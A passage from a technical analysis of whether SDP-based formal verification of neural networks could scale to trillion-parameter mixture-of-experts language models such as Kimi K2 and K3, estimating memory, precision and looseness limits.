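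The factor n/2 comes partly from raising every κᵢ by the same amount. If the negative eigenvector is concentrated on a few neurons, raising only their κᵢ might repair the matrix with a much smaller loss. The solver would still need to prove that no negative eigenvalue remains.

A long Lanczos run could do that with high probability. If the eigenvalues span a range of 1, about 640,000 steps, a fiftieth of the solver's 30 million, would reduce the chance of a miss to one in a million. A layer-by-layer Cholesky factorization would be rigorous, but it needs far more memory and computation. With 1,000 tokens, each layer has 50 million activations, so one layer's block alone fills 20 petabytes in double precision. The whole factorization would take about 10²⁵ operations, four times the compute used to train Kimi K2.

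Faster matrix multiplication does not remove this storage limit. "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI that month, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalized in the proof checker Lean. Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, which is the only part of the result needed here. Factoring a dense matrix has the same exponent. In the round case, the number of operations would fall from about 10²⁹ to 7 × 10²¹, ignoring constant factors that could be enormous. But the matrix would still have 2.5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and an algorithm that works on all of them has to store them or recompute them whenever it needs them.

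Kimi K3's routed experts use 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and 8-bit formats round numbers by up to several percent. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic, even one accurate to ten digits, therefore doesn't cover the network that runs unless the relaxation also allows for the rounding.

### How far the measured gaps extend

The two like-for-like comparisons of network size for the full SDP are discouraging if taken at face value. The verified share fell from 80% with five hidden layers to 47% with eight, or 11 points per layer. At that rate it would reach zero at about 12 layers, and Kimi K2 has 61. The gap more than doubled between CNN-A and CNN-B, as the number of activations doubled. If the gap grew at the same rate over another doubling of activations, nothing would be verified, and Kimi K2 has 125 times as many activations as CNN-B for a single token.

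Neither line is very reliable, because many different curves pass through two points. Verified accuracy is also a poor quantity to extrapolate, because it depends on how many images have a margin larger than the gap and can therefore fall steeply while the bound loosens gradually. There is no clean comparison of the effect of width alone on trained networks.

Networks with Lipschitz training show that size need not determine the gap. On photos with an allowed distance of 24/255, the SDP-CROWN verifier of Chiu and colleagues left a gap of 9 points on ConvSmall but only 4.5 on ConvDeep. On their largest network (nine layers and 65,546 neurons), the gap was 9 points at a distance of only 8/255. How strongly a network amplifies small changes probably matters more than its number of neurons. That makes the results hard to extend to frontier models, because no one has given a competitive language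 model a useful Lipschitz bound.

Theory supports extrapolating the direction of the trend with depth, but not its rate. Zhang describes vectors that turn gradually from layer to layer, and nothing in that description implies that the turning stops at ten layers or a hundred. For width, the clearest theoretical figure is for bound propagation, which can lose a factor of up to √n in tightness when it encloses an n-dimensional ball in a box. A ball around one token of Kimi K2 has 7,168 dimensions, so the factor is at most 85. For a ball around a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it is at most about 2,700. The theorem covers only one ReLU layer and a ball centered at zero, so these figures indicate scale and are not predictions.

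Ataei's measurements on single GPT-2 heads allow a rough calculation for transformers. Suppose a verifier passes sets from layer to layer, and each layer's bound makes the next set too wide by the median gap of one head. Over 61 layers, the excess compounds as follows.

| Radius, as a share of token length | Excess per layer | Total widening over 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.7 times |
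| 0.5% | 4.8% | 17 times |
| 1% | 13.5% | 2,300 times |

The calculation is crude because a whole layer contains many heads, experts and normalizations, whose errors could partly cancel or add up. It is also optimistic in keeping the excess per layer constant, since the sets get wider as they pass through the network and the measured gap rises with the width of the set. A set that starts at 0.5% and ends up 17 times too wide would be outside the range in which anyone has measured the relaxation.

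### Fixing neurons that cannot switch

SDP-FO has handled networks with 20,000 activations. To reduce the round case to that size, pruning neurons that are always on or always off would have to remove all but one in every 250,000.

Kimi K3's neurons also have no exact on or off state. The formula in *GC-MoE K3* is

φ(g, u) = [4 tanh(g/4) σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)],

where g and u are the neuron's two inputs and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first bracket acts as the gate. When g is below −10, the gate is within 0.0002 of zero, and when g is large, the gate approaches 4. A verifier could replace a saturated gate with a constant plus a small error term. The neuron would then no longer need its own product constraint, but the errors of tens of thousands of neurons per layer would add up, and later layers could amplify them.

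Fixing the router's choices saves more. If the router provably selects the same eight experts for every input in the set, the other 376 can be left out of that layer. Checking this needs no SDP. Kimi K3's router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a sigmoid to each result, adds a constant for each expert and takes the 16 highest scores. Over a ball of radius ρ, the product with an expert's weight vector w ranges from exactly ρ‖w‖ below its value at the center to ρ‖w‖ above it. The sigmoid preserves order, so the range of every score is easy to compute.

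The difficulty is the number of expert selections. In Kimi K2, each token of a 1,000-token prompt passes through 60 routers, which makes 60,000 selections. If 99.9% are fixed, 60 are still open. Each open selection adds experts to the relaxation and widens the sets that reach later layers, which makes later selections harder to fix.

### Verifying one component at a time

The parts of a frontier model are small enough for existing solvers. An expert in Kimi K2 has 7,168 inputs and 2,048 neurons, so n is 9,216, slightly less than for CNN-A. A routed expert in Kimi K3 is smaller, with 3,584 inputs and 3,072 neurons. The solver would need new constraints for the smooth gate, but memory would not be a problem.

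Joining the parts is much harder. To pass a box on to the next layer, the verifier needs an upper and a lower bound on each of an expert's 7,168 outputs, so it must solve 14,336 problems. At the three hours that Dathathri and colleagues allowed for each problem on a convolutional network, using a P100, one expert would take almost five years, and Kimi K2 has 23,040 routed experts. Newer processors would shorten this considerably, and bound propagation would shorten it far more. But a box discards the relations between outputs that the SDP was meant to keep, and the resulting looseness compounds from layer to layer.

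One way to avoid joining the parts is to use normalization, which gives every token's vector the same length, apart from learned scaling, whatever the prompt. A proof that covers the whole ball of that radius therefore holds for every prompt, with no need to follow the earlier layers. This would give a guarantee for a router, an expert or a small monitoring classifier that reads normalized values. But the ball's radius is 100% of the vector's length, and the relaxation of a GPT-2 head was already loose at 1%. Many properties would also be false on the whole ball, because it contains vectors that no prompt produces.

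### Smaller input sets

Letting only part of the prompt vary reduces the problem more than any other step. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so changing the last token does not affect the activations of earlier tokens. For Kimi K2 with fixed routing and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the last token has 2.5 million activations and 3.9 million attention scores. This gives n = 6.4 million, less than the 8 million rows of cuHALLaR's largest published run.

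The other requirements are also easier to meet. The rank-10 factor takes 256 megabytes. The permitted eigenvalue error for a margin of 1 rises to 3 × 10⁻⁷, about five times the rounding error of single precision. The solver's 3 × 10⁷ Lanczos steps would take roughly seven hours on 64 H200s, mostly spent reading the weights from memory. Almost all the keys are constant too, so most attention scores become linear in the query, which removes many of the products that make transformers hard to bound.

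This is the only case where a full SDP on a trillion-parameter model looks feasible with existing hardware. However, the input set has to be small for the bounds to stay useful through 61 layers, and a small ball around one token's vector normally contains no other word's vector. If an early token varies instead, nearly every later activation varies with it, and n is in the billions again.

### Which obstacle binds first

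The next table gives the approximate n at which each obstacle becomes serious. The memory limits are those of the 64 H200s.

| Obstacle | Approximate n |
|---|---|
| Relaxation too loose, eight hidden layers | 1,600 |
| Bounds too loose, three hidden layers (CNN-B) | 20,000 |
| Exact eigenvalue from a dense routine | 100,000 |
| Storing the dense matrix | 1.5 million |
| Single precision too coarse for a margin of 1 | 30 million |
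| Storing a factor at the guaranteed rank | 140 million |
| Storing 200 Lanczos vectors | 11 billion |
| Storing a rank-10 factor | 230 billion |

Loose bounds are the first obstacle to scaling by a wide margin, at least for networks without training that makes them easier to verify. The final eigenvalue check is the next obstacle, although a probabilistic check would postpone it. The table has no row for computing time because it depends mainly on the number of properties and prompts. It is feasible to solve one verification problem even with billions of activations, but not a hundred thousand of them.

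Low-rank factorization mainly addresses the dense matrix in the fourth row. Reducing the problem in the first row requires a tighter relaxation, and the known ones bring the memory problem back. In the round case, the doubly non-negative relaxation would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ inequalities. Storing one multiplier for each would take 200 exabytes, twice as much as the matrix that the factorization avoids.
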